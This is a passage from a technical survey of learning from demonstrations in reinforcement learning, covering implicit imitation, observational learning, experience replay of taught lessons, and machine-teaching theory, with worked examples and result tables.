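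In the experiment, each route to the goal split into loops with an upper and a lower branch. Penalties had taught the mentor to take the upper branches, while the learner's best policy was to take the lower ones. The four layouts differed in the length of the loops but had routes of equal length, and Price and Boutilier adjusted the penalties to make them about equally hard for an ordinary learner. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten per cell, in which the watching learner found its own best policy:

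| Rate | Fracture 0.5 | Fracture 1.7 | Fracture 3.5 | Fracture 6.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6 | | | |
| 0.01 | 7 | | | |
| 0.005 | 9 | 0 | | |
| 0.001 | | 8 | | |
| 0.0005 | | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.00005 | | | | 10 |
| 0.00001 | | | | 10 |

Price and Boutilier call the numbers in the first column initial exploration rates and conclude that higher fracture calls for more exploration. But success rises as these numbers fall, so their conclusion fits the results only if the numbers are rates at which exploration decays, with smaller numbers meaning longer exploration. They left some cells empty to save computing time. With ten runs per cell, a difference between seven and nine successes means little, but at 0.005 the learner succeeded in nine of ten runs with a fracture of 0.5 and in none with a fracture of 1.7.

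Fracture is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because calculating it requires already knowing the learner's best policy. It also does not account for the learner's problem in the room. The expert and learner have the same goal, G, and the same moves, so the same actions are best for both on every square. The learner misses the lower doorway only because the expert starts somewhere else.

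### Learners that find a use for the expert by themselves

In implicit imitation, the designer decides that the learner will watch another agent and how it will use what it sees. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Heess and colleagues, 2019) left both to the learner. A second agent was placed in the learner's environment, but the learner was rewarded only for doing its own task and was given no hint that the other agent was worth watching. The paper calls the second agent a teacher, but it was a passively observed expert that had no information that it was being watched.

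The first task had two rooms and eight corners, and the expert always knew which corner held the goal. The expert's presence made no difference if the learner could see the goal too. If the goal was hidden from the learner, its best policy alone was to visit all eight corners. With an expert in view, it did no better at first, but then learned to use the expert's movements and reached the goal much sooner. In the largest of three layouts, a learner on its own sometimes failed to find the goal, while one that had learned about experts in the smaller layouts succeeded almost from the start.

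In theory, adding an expert can't lower the best result a learner can achieve, because the learner could always ignore the expert. The best result improves if the expert's movements reveal something hidden, such as which corner is the right one. The learner can benefit without copying. In one test, two fruits looked alike to the learner, and the one that was good for the expert was bad for the learner. The learner worked out which fruit the expert was heading for and took the other. In another test, neither agent knew which fruit was good, but the expert changed colour after eating. The learner let the expert take the risk of eating first, then went for the right fruit.

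When Borsa and colleagues restricted the learner's view to its immediate surroundings, it learned to find the expert, stay close and follow it to the goal, even in a nine-room layout it had never seen. But it had learned little about the rooms. With the expert gone, it went for any goal already in view and otherwise waited in its starting room for the expert to appear. The researchers fixed this by hiding the expert with a probability that they raised in stages from 25% to 100%.

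Their experts mostly had information that the learner lacked. An expert with nothing but skill turned out to be much harder to learn from, as Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found. They explain why with a common learning rule, the policy gradient, which changes the learner's policy in proportion to

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

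where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability with which the learner chose its action at step t, ∇ marks the direction of change that would make that action more likely, and Rₜ is all the reward that followed. Suppose the learner sees an expert unlock a door but earns nothing itself on that trip. Every Rₜ is zero, so the whole sum is zero, and the sight of the open door changes nothing.

Their remedy was to also train the learner's network to predict what it would see next. When an expert unexpectedly opens a door, the prediction is wrong, and the network can learn from the error even without a reward. They tested this in a game in which agents had to visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order, earning 1 point for each correct goal and losing 1.5 for each wrong one. Agents trained alone learned to stop after the first goal, which was always safe. So did agents that trained beside experts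 but made no predictions. With the prediction training, some runs still failed completely, but in most the learners ended up better than the experts. These learners waited while an expert took the penalties of finding the order, then followed the expert.

Like Borsa's learner, these learners came to depend on having an expert present. After about 500,000 episodes with experts, one had become worse at playing alone. When Ndousse and colleagues switched it to training alone three-quarters of the time, it kept its ability to play both with experts and alone, and played better alone than agents that had never had an expert. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* that how well a learner does after the expert leaves depends on what it stores. They gave simulated learners ten episodes with an expert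 and ten without. Once the expert had gone, a learner that had been drawn towards it and stored only Q-values did worse than one that had always been alone. A learner drawn in the same way that also kept a map went on improving, because following the expert had taken it through the useful parts of the grid and it could plan new routes from there.

The mentors may also be learners, equally tempted to watch instead of searching. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, put ten language-model agents in front of 25 slot machines. In each round an agent could look at another's last choice and payout before making its own, but reading and deliberating used up a fixed allowance of text. A simple hand-written rule for when to look and at whom earned more than the same rule without looking, so the information was useful. Yet none of the three small language models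 tested did clearly better in a group than alone with the same allowance. With one model, 93% of the time, agents copied a machine better than any they had found themselves. But the group tried far fewer machines, and some agents deliberated so long that they had no allowance left to play. Forcing agents to search for themselves in some rounds did not close the gap.

### Another agent's experience and nothing else

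All the learners so far also acted for themselves. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied a learner that did not. They trained pairs of networks on Atari video games, identical except for their random starting weights. The active network played and learned as usual. The passive one never played during training but learned from the same data in the same order, including the actions and rewards that Price and Boutilier's learner does not get.

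The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that had been enough for its partner. Across 57 games, the two disagreed on the best action in more than three-quarters of the situations in the data. In a harsher test, the researchers copied a trained agent and trained the copy on games that the original went on playing. The copy started out playing just as well as the original but quickly got worse in all except the easiest games.

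The passive agent does worse because it misjudges actions that the active agent rarely takes. The data contains few examples of these actions, so a network has to estimate their value from similar cases, and some of the estimates are too high. An active agent that overestimates an action will try it, receive less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. A passive agent gets to try the action only after it has stopped learning. A learner that stores its values in a table can avoid these errors if the data covers every action often enough. Ostrovski and colleagues found that training the passive network harder on the same data made it perform worse, whereas replacing 10% to 20% of the data with its own play helped substantially, and replacing half closed the gap with the active agent.

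Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the experiment with agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside that model. Across 31 tasks, the passive agents again tended to do worse, even though facts about how the world works don't depend on who collected them. They learned to exploit mistakes in their models, and then ended up in situations the data didn't cover, where the models were even less accurate. Recordings of expert play alone didn't prevent this. Adding recordings of an agent exploring helped, and so did a little practice in the actual environment. One agent caught up with its active partner after taking a number of steps there equal to 6% of the recorded data.

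### What the expert's behaviour leaves out

A very good expert can be a poor one to watch. When it acts for its own reward, it has no reason to leave the good route, so it doesn't show how to get back to it. Price and Boutilier mention earlier research on copying human operators, in which highly trained people who experienced a narrow range of situations produced less reliable copies than people who made more mistakes. The passive Atari players also came closer to their partners' performance when those partners acted more randomly.

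The learner also doesn't see why the expert acts as it does. The expert in the room might avoid the lower doorway because it is blocked, dangerous or out of the way, and its route along the top row would look the same in each case. Sometimes the reason matters. Price and Boutilier cite work showing that learning from a perfect expert can be disastrous when the expert sees more than the learner does. The expert takes a risky route because it can see the hazards, and the learner follows but can't see them.

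Finally, nobody corrects a learner that only watches. The 6% of extra practice in the work of Chen and colleagues was easy to provide because it took place in simulation, where an agent can fall over as often as it needs to. In the game of hidden orders, the penalty for a wrong goal was larger than the reward for a right one, and agents left to learn from their own errors stopped looking. Practice also corrects only the mistakes that show up in the learner's own rewards. In the room, a learner that climbs to the top row still gets its reward at the end of every trip, and the expert keeps walking past along the same route however often the learner makes this mistake.

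## Demonstrations given as lessons

Unlike the expert walking along the top row, a teacher could correct the learner by taking it through the lower doorway and letting it record the trip. Such a record is one of Lin's taught lessons. Because the teacher steers the learner's own body, the record includes the actions and rewards that Price and Boutilier's learner lacked. The learner stores the lesson with the records of its own trips and applies the same learning rule to both.

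### Replaying a lesson from the end

This example uses the last four steps of the route through the lower doorway. They start from the doorway, A, and the next three squares, B, C and D. The step from D enters G and earns a reward of 1. As before, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and all Q-values start at 0.

If the learner replays the steps in the order they happened, the first pass changes only the value of the last step, just as a real trip would. Lin's learner starts at the end instead. It raises the step from D to 0.5. When it comes to the step from C, square D already has a value, so that step rises to 0.225 straight away. The reward gets all the way back to A in a single pass:

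| Replay | Step from A | Step from B | Step from C | Step from D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwards, once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Backwards, once | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| Forwards, four times | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Backwards, four times | 0.365 | 0.532 | 0.731 | 0.938 |
| Correct value | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |

In his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), Lin made the reward travel faster still. The learner updates each step towards

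R = r + γ · [ (1 − λ) · V′ + λ · R′ ]

where V′ is the learner's current estimate for the next state, R′ is the same quantity R already computed for the next step of the lesson, and λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0 this is the rule used in the table. With λ at 1 the learner relies on the reward that actually followed, and one backward pass would bring every step halfway to its correct value. On a task in which a simulated robot had to pass through a door, raising λ from 0 to 0.7 cut the number of trials needed to reach a good standard from 280 to 65.

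The lesson gives values only to the steps it contains, but it also helps the learner explore elsewhere. Before the lesson, the learner could learn only from a step into G. Afterwards, every square on the demonstrated route has a positive value, so the learner has a much larger target to find by chance.

### Why a lesson can contain mistakes

Suppose the teacher overshoots at D and hits the outer wall to the right before stepping up into G. The lesson now contains two actions from the same square. The correct value of stepping up is 1, while stepping into the wall is worth 0.9, because it leaves the learner in D and delays the reward by one step. After one backward pass, the learner's estimates are 0.5 and 0.225, so it already chooses to step up. A program that copied the lesson would have seen each action once and might walk into the wall half the time.

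Copying of this kind is supervised learning, and Lin listed its drawbacks. The teacher must supply examples for most of the situations the learner will meet and be available again when a new one comes up. The teacher must also be an expert, because a learner that only copies cannot surpass its teacher. Lin's learner can improve on the lesson through its own rewards. It can also learn from a recorded failure, because replaying a collision lowers the value of the step that caused it.

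But the learner can only compare actions that it or the teacher has tried. If the lesson goes through the upper doorway, replay will make that route attractive, and the learner is in much the same position as after watching the expert. It can still learn an optimal policy despite the imperfect lesson, but only if it finds the lower doorway by exploring.

Replay can also mislead a learner. Lin gives the example of an action that brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and none the other 20%. A learner that repeatedly replays one unpenalized attempt will conclude that the action is harmless. Lessons from a skilled teacher carry this risk because they consist mostly of successes. Lin limited the risk by replaying each taught lesson with a probability that fell from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. The learner also kept acting for itself, unlike the passive Atari players, so it could find out when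 an action was worse than it had seemed in replay.

### Two lessons in a world with enemies

Lin tested teaching in a simulated world of 25 by 25 squares containing obstacles, fifteen pieces of food and four enemies that tended to chase the learner. The learner earned 0.4 for each piece of food and lost 1 if it died by running into an enemy or running out of energy. It could see only its surroundings. Lin used neural networks to estimate the values because there were far too many situations to store in a table.

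Lin ran two studies of seven experiments each. In every experiment, the learners trained on 300 randomly generated environments, and after every 20, Lin tested them on 50 others with learning switched off. He recorded two lessons for the taught learners by playing the game himself, and got all the food both times. He picked the environment for the lessons because it contained a few instructive situations.

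In the easier study, Lin designed the learner to treat every direction alike, so whatever it discovered about going north also applied to going south, east and west. The lessons made a negligible difference. In the harder study, the learner had a separate network for each action and had to learn each action from scratch. The lessons noticeably sped up learning but did not significantly change final performance.

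In the harder study, according to the thesis, a Q-learner without replay needed 200 plays to average eight pieces of food. Replaying its own experience cut this to 80, and adding the two lessons cut it to 60. Most of the reduction came from replay, which needs no teacher. This is unsurprising because food was scattered all over the world, so a beginner soon found some by accident. Lin expected teaching to matter more in tasks where a learner seldom finds a reward by chance.

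The best learner, which had received the lessons, collected all the food in 39.9% of 8,000 new environments. Lin, playing with the same restricted view, collected it all most of the time. He noticed that he was planning ahead and remembering where he had seen food. The learners could do neither, so they could have learned only part of how he played, however many lessons they received.

### The robot that avoided its charger

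Lin's other example is a simulated robot that had to dock with a battery charger. It had to line up precisely in front of the charger and then drive into it hard enough to make a tight connection. Without a teacher, it failed to learn the task. Early in training it learned to avoid obstacles, and the charger was an obstacle. After one lesson, which showed how to dock from a single position, it could learn the task, and after four lessons it learned quickly.

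The rewards in the thesis show how the robot got trapped. Docking earned 100 and a collision earned −10. With γ at 0.9, a robot eight steps from the charger could expect a return of about 48 from docking properly, enough to justify risking a few collisions. But a robot that has never docked has learned only that collisions earn −10 and avoiding them earns 0. As its estimates of ordinary collisions improve, it becomes less likely to try docking, the one collision that earns a positive reward. A lesson gives it a record of that collision and its reward.

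When Lin repeated the experiment with more randomness in the robot's choices, the untaught robot failed completely in only two of seven runs. In the other five, it docked a few times by chance, then learned quickly and often ended up as good as a taught robot. On the door task, the untaught robot took 280 trials to reach a modest standard, compared with 20 for a robot given three lessons and 10 for one given ten. Teaching helped less with wall following, where rewards were frequent, and two lessons were about as useful as five.

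Lin admitted that he steered the robot imperfectly, since he often couldn't tell which action was best from its point of view. This made little difference to ordinary replay, but it mattered when he tried a rule that assumed the teacher was always right. Whenever the robot valued another action above the one in the lesson, the rule either lowered the value of that other action or raised the value of the lesson's action. The rule tended to help with three lessons, but with ten the improvement was marginal at best, possibly because the lessons weren't all optimal.

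### What the teacher chose and what the learner stored

The explicit teaching in Lin's method took place before the replay began. Lin chose starting positions for the robot and an environment with instructive situations for the survival game, and he demonstrated both tasks only to teach the learner. The rest of the method uses the stored data, and the learning rule takes no account of who produced a record or why.

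Lin's experiments don't show how much his choice of starting points contributed. He compared different numbers of lessons, but never compared lessons from chosen starting points with the same number from random ones. The docking robot may have needed a well-chosen lesson, or any record of a successful docking may have been enough.

### Replayed demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning

Replay became a standard part of deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks estimate the values, and this made demonstrations easy to add. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) describes a learner that trains on the demonstrations before it first acts and never deletes them from its memory. It also has a rule similar to Lin's correction for a perfect teacher. As *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) sets it out, the learner tries to reduce

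max over a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a, a_E) ] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the expert's action in state s, and l is 0 for that action and positive for every other. The result is zero only when the expert's action beats all the others by a margin. This partly brings back copying, along with its dependence on a good teacher. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017) reports that human demonstrations could replace hand-tuned intermediate rewards when robots learned to insert objects.

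A common method today is to draw half of each training batch from demonstrations and half from the learner's own experience (Ball and colleagues, 2023). Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used it on a problem similar to Lin's docking task. Their robot arm had to pick up tofu without damaging it, so they penalised the arm for the stress it caused. They recorded 20 demonstrations by steering the simulated arm from a keyboard, taking care to be gentle. The table gives averages over three simulated runs, with peak stress measured only when the arm succeeded.

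| Training | Success rate | Peak stress (pascals) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0.90 | 32,900 |
| Task reward and stress penalty | 0.00 | none measured |
| Penalty, after practice on a rigid object | 0.90 | 22,600 |
| Demonstrations, no penalty | 0.95 | 23,900 |
| Demonstrations and penalty | 0.97 | 17,800 |
| Copying the demonstrations | 0.44 | 13,400 |

With the penalty alone, the arm learned not to touch the tofu, just as Lin's robot learned to avoid its charger. Twenty demonstrations solved the problem, and the arm succeeded more than twice as often as one that only copied them. Practising on a rigid object first also worked, so again demonstrations weren't the only solution. The arm that had the demonstrations but no penalty squeezed much harder than the one that only copied. It could improve on the demonstrations because it judged them by its own reward, but that reward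 didn't measure gentleness, so it lost some of the teachers' care.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that replay works best when combined with some copying. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared many combinations of methods on simulated robot arms. The fastest learner replayed demonstrations and started from a policy that copied them. Replay helped in every setting, though its relative benefit shrank on harder tasks. That seems to contradict Lin's expectation, but these tasks gave frequent rewards, so the learners did not depend on luck to get started. Replay helped even though nobody had performed the demonstrations to help a learner. They were 5,000 to 10,000 recordings per task from another agent's training, filtered for high reward.

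In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that reward only success, mostly with 200 demonstrations each. They found that a learner that begins by copying the demonstrations can quickly lose the skill, because its value estimates start out random and it changes its policy to suit them. Some learners then needed between 100,000 and a million steps to regain their initial performance. The researchers used the demonstrations to train the value estimates as well as the policy, and added a penalty for moving away from the copied policy. This largely prevented the loss, and on one task it saved about a million steps compared with the strongest alternatives. The advantage was small when the copied policy succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, because there was much less skill to protect.

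Some robot trainers now add to the lessons while the robot is learning. In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026), a person can take over when a real robot makes a mistake, and the correction goes into the same memory as the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The person's lessons therefore depend on that robot's mistakes, whereas Lin's were prepared in advance.

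## Choosing demonstrations for what they reveal

A teacher has to decide what to show a learner, and good performance is often a poor choice. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, use the example of billiards. A good player uses each shot to set up an easy next one, so anyone watching sees mostly easy shots. A beginner can't position the balls as well and soon faces hard shots they have never seen anyone play. A teacher would set up hard shots on purpose, even though a good player would avoid those positions.

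Walsh and Goschin asked how short a demonstration can be and still let a learner work out how its environment behaves. The answer depends heavily on whether the learner knows that someone chose the demonstration to help it learn.

### How few examples are enough

Suppose a floor has n squares and at most one of them hides a trap. If there is a trap, the teacher can teach the learner the whole floor with one example, by stepping on that square and opening the trap. If there is no trap, the teacher has to step on every square, because a learner that has seen n − 1 safe squares still can't rule out a trap under the last one.

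The *teaching dimension* is the number of examples that the best teacher needs in the hardest case. If C is the set of all possibilities, then

TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |S| : c is the only member of C consistent with S }

where S is a set of examples and |S| is its size. For the floor, the teaching dimension is n. The learner only has to reject whatever contradicts the examples. It needn't know that it has a teacher.

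Even so, the learner benefits from the teacher's choices. Suppose there are n switches, each wired to its own lamp. The learner knows which switch goes with which lamp but has to find out what each position does. It can't work out one position from the other, because a faulty switch may leave its lamp on, or off, in both. A teacher can cover everything in two examples by showing any setting of the switches and then its exact opposite. A mentor with its own aims might flip one switch at a time, and the learner would then need n + 1 examples.

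A learner can do better still if it knows it has a teacher. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) point out in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* that, in a case like the floor, a helpful teacher would show the trap if there were one. If the teacher steps on one safe square and stops, the learner can conclude that there is no trap anywhere, so it needs only one example instead of n.

The resulting measure is the *subset teaching dimension*. To calculate it, one lists the smallest teaching sets for every possibility, then reduces each to its smallest part that does not also belong to a teaching set for any other possibility. "Square 1 is safe" belongs only to the teaching set for "no trap", so it can replace the whole set. One then repeats the process with the reduced sets until none of them shrinks.

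The teacher and learner can each do this calculation alone, without agreeing on anything beforehand. If they could agree on a code, they could cheat by letting example 12 stand for possibility 12, and any lesson would take only one example. Zilles and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring the method to work the same way however one numbers the examples and possibilities.

The same reasoning helps with rules about when an action works. Suppose an action succeeds only if certain facts are true, such as a taxi being on the same square as its passenger. If the learner is unaware of the teacher, the teacher shows the action succeeding when only the necessary facts are true, then failing as the teacher removes each of those facts in turn. A learner aware of the teacher needs only the first example, because it can assume the teacher left out every unnecessary fact.

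But additional true information can confuse an aware learner. Suppose that in a row of three squares, every square after a safe one is also safe. To teach an aware learner "safe from square 2 on", the teacher only has to show either that square 1 is unsafe or that square 2 is safe. To teach "safe from square 3 on", it only has to show either that square 2 is unsafe or that square 3 is safe. If the learner sees that square 1 is unsafe and square 3 is safe, the first fact suggests "safe from square 2 on" and the other suggests "safe from square 3 on", though both facts are true in either case. An unaware learner doesn't have this problem, since more examples can only rule out more possibilities. Zilles and colleagues proposed a second measure, the recursive teaching dimension, that avoids the confusion, and *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists several later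 variants.

### What the learner can infer when the teacher stops

In a noisy environment one example is rarely enough. Suppose the learner has to find out how often a coin lands heads, to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees this after

H(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

flips. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, that is 185 flips. If the learner is unaware of the teacher, Walsh and Goschin showed, the teacher should flip the coin 185 times and stop. That is no help at all, since the learner would need the same number on its own.

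But the teacher knows the coin's true bias, so it can choose when to stop flipping. In Walsh and Goschin's scheme for an aware learner, the teacher stops as soon as the proportion of heads is within ε/2 of the truth, or after H(ε, δ) flips if that hasn't happened by then. The learner knows this rule and uses the proportion it has seen as its estimate of the bias. With a fair coin, the first two flips have a 50% chance of giving one head and one tail, which ends the lesson. The teacher can stop within ten flips of a fair coin about three times in four.

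By themselves, two flips are almost worthless as evidence. The learner can rely on them only because the teacher, which knows the answer, judged them sufficient. Unlike the teacher, experimenters don't already know the right result, so they are rightly warned against stopping as soon as their results look right.

The average number of flips now grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving ε doubles the average lesson rather than quadrupling it, as it would for an unaware learner. Lessons are shorter because the proportion of heads fluctuates around its true value and usually comes close long before it can be relied on to stay there. Walsh and Goschin proved the 1/ε rate for normally distributed outcomes, using a continuous approximation, and simulations with coins gave consistent results.

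If the learner also sees the order of the flips, it can learn from the teacher's decision to continue. Suppose it only has to learn whether the coin favours heads or tails. The teacher flips once and stops if the result matches the coin's bias. Otherwise, the teacher flips once more and stops, whatever the second result. After a second flip, the learner concludes that the coin favours the opposite of the first result, because otherwise the teacher would have stopped. So two heads in a row can teach the learner that the coin favours tails, whereas an unaware learner would, if anything, conclude that it favours heads.

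The same approach works for slot machines with unknown payouts. To teach an unaware learner about ten machines, with ε and δ as before, the teacher must play each one 300 times, or 3,000 times in total. For an aware learner, it can leave each machine as soon as the average payout is about right. If it could play all the machines at once, another round might spoil an average that was already correct. Walsh and Goschin found that playing the machines separately was quicker when there were few of them, but playing them together was quicker when there were many.

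All this teaches the payout of every machine, which may be more than the learner needs. Walsh and Goschin note that if the learner knows that only one machine is best and the mentor just wants to show which one, a single play of that machine might be enough.

### When the teacher has to travel

In the room with two doorways, the expert has to walk to the lower doorway to show it, and the learner sees every step on the way. The best lesson in such a task is the shortest walk that contains enough examples. Finding that walk is a separate planning problem on the same map, in which the expert aims to inform the learner rather than to reach G.

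Walsh and Goschin showed that this problem is hard to solve exactly. For example, if each city on a map has an unknown reward, the teacher has to visit every city to teach all the rewards, so the shortest lesson is the shortest tour. Finding that tour is the travelling salesman problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case.

Their practical algorithm has two stages. The teacher first ignores travel and builds a set of examples, repeatedly adding the one that covers the most of what is still missing. It then goes to the nearest example, demonstrates it and moves on to the next nearest. The resulting route may not be the shortest, and an aware learner could mistake a needless detour for a clue. Walsh and Goschin therefore require the teacher and learner to use the same approximations, so that each can predict what the other will do.

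The algorithm was tested on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. The learner had to learn which conditions allowed the taxi to move, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off. Teaching all of this took 63 steps for an unaware learner and 45 for an aware one. The teacher often used the corners of the grid, where many irrelevant facts are true at once and can be ruled out together.

The second test used a row of ten bits. One action flips the first bit, and another tries to copy every bit one place along but sometimes fails. If the reward comes only when all the bits are 1, an expert fills the row with 1s and never changes them back. Even if copying fails half the time, a learner watching this expert gets, on average, only two useful observations of each bit per game. A teacher keeps the 0s and 1s alternating, so every attempt at copying tests the whole row.

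In a version with only two unreliable bits, the teacher needed about 14,610 steps on average to teach an unaware learner and 362 to teach an aware one. The difference was much smaller in the taxi task, probably because nothing in that task happens by chance and the teacher doesn't have to repeat its examples.

A teacher must also decide whether a demonstration is worth giving. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison have the learner report how much reward it expects before each trip. The teacher demonstrates only if that figure is well below what the teacher could earn. In the room, a learner that uses the upper doorway expects 0.31 and the teacher could earn 0.48, so the teacher shows it the lower doorway. A learner that wrongly expects 0.6 gets no demonstration, because it will discover its mistake by trying.

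A learner can correct its optimistic mistakes by exploring, because they lead it to the places where it can discover them. Pessimistic mistakes keep it away from such places, so the teacher corrects them with demonstrations. Walsh and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations depends only on how many pessimistic mistakes the learner can make.

### Teaching what to aim for

A demonstration can also teach a learner what is worth pursuing. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner doesn't see any rewards. It assumes that the mentor is acting well and works out which rewards would explain its actions. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid of six squares:

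```
T  g  A
.  .  B
```

The trip ends at T. Square g is grey and the others are white. Suppose entering any square carries a penalty, and the teacher wants to show that the penalty for grey is high. From B, the routes through g and around it both take three steps. A teacher that starts there and avoids g shows only that the penalty for grey is at least as large as the penalty for white.

From A, the route through g takes two steps and the route around it takes four, so a teacher that goes around shows much more. Let a white square cost 1 and the grey one x, with γ at 0.9 and the squares at both ends included. Going around is the better choice if

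1 + 0.9x + 0.81 ≥ 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656

which means that x is at least 2.54. The learner still doesn't know the exact cost, but it doesn't need to, because any x above 2.54 leads to the same behaviour.

In larger tasks, the reward is a weighted sum of several features of a state, and the learner has to find the weights. From each demonstrated step, it can infer that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative, which rules out some combinations of weights. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents an algorithm that repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the most combinations. The starting points it chose were typically places like A, where two options were almost equally good. A learner given demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well in two of the tasks,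 and about eight times as many in two others.

Brown and Niekum found a flaw in this method. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner concludes that their values are exactly equal. The remaining combinations of weights then have zero total volume, so the algorithm stops as if nothing were left to learn. Their own algorithm first works out everything the learner must know to behave correctly, then picks demonstrations until they cover all of it. They compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight kinds of square.

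| How the steps were chosen | Steps shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cakmak and Lopes | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |
| Brown and Niekum | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

Lin's work on taught lessons lacks this comparison. Choosing the steps well, while keeping their number about the same, cut the share of wrong actions from about 10% to under 1%. This result may not apply to Lin's learners, because they had to learn from the rewards they received, while Brown and Niekum's learner already had a model of its environment and only had to infer the rewards.

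The teacher also has to know which learner it is teaching. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) describes two learners that are identical except that one action always works for the first but sometimes fails for the second. Depending on how often the action fails, the best demonstration can differ between the two.

Human learners vary even more. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a program that teaches people how a robot will behave. It estimates what a person believes about the robot and plans a sequence of examples to correct those beliefs. People learned more when they could also ask what the robot would do in a situation of their choice than when they saw only the program's examples.

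### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

Few people choose the best demonstrations without help. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot to cross a map by choosing where its demonstrations should start. Five of the 40 who received no advice chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who were advised to look for places with several reasonable routes and avoid those where the alternatives were obviously bad. The advice left the robot less uncertain in all four tasks, although with ten people per group the difference was statistically significant in only one.

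People do behave differently when they are trying to teach, however. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher that chooses a trip j to convey a reward function R with probability

P(j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R from j)^α

where a higher α means a stronger preference for revealing trips. The observer in this model assumes that it is watching someone who is simply doing the task.

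In their first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show a partner which one it was. For two of the goals, one route was more revealing than another. People showing the goal to a partner took the more revealing route an average of 1.8 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

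The second experiment, with another 60 people, used three colours of tile, each of which could be harmless or carry a two-point penalty. People who were showing crossed more of the harmless colours and often went back and forth over them. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people who were doing the task. An efficient agent would have no reason to loop like this, but looping makes clear that a tile is safe. The teachers lost no points by looping on harmless tiles, and both groups won about the same number of points.

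Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded trips to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program. It learned the tile values more accurately from people who were showing, even though it assumed that everyone was simply doing the task.

### When the learner is wrong about having a teacher

A program might learn even more if it assumes that a teacher chose its demonstrations. Brown and Niekum built a learner that favors rewards under which the demonstrations look correct and well chosen. A setting, λ, controls how strongly it assumes they were well chosen, and at zero it becomes an ordinary learner. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it needed fewer demonstrations than an ordinary learner. But this was a best case, because the demonstrations were selected by the same method the learner assumed.

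Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In their example, a robot that knows it may use the pavement watches a person to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either, whereas a teacher always walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed.

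Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes the person isn't teaching, it raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two-thirds, but if it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain. If the person wasn't teaching, this certainty is unjustified, and the robot may avoid the grass for good.

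Milli and Dragan proved that the four possible combinations always rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. The mentor is teaching and the learner knows it.
2. The mentor is teaching but the learner doesn't know it.
3. The mentor isn't teaching and the learner doesn't think it is.
4. The mentor isn't teaching but the learner thinks it is.

The proof assumes that the mentor and learner want the same outcome, and it compares each combination with the next. The first is at least as good as the second because its learner responds optimally to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching helps an unaware learner at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. The third is at least as good as the fourth because its learner responds optimally to a mentor that isn't teaching.

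With real people, the risk was greater than the theory predicts. Milli and Dragan used the trips from the coloured-tile experiment and found that the learner that assumed teaching did slightly worse even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. The rest behaved more as if they were just doing the task. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the learner that assumed teaching by about ten percentage points and hardly affected the other learner. That wasn't enough to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the learner a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help.

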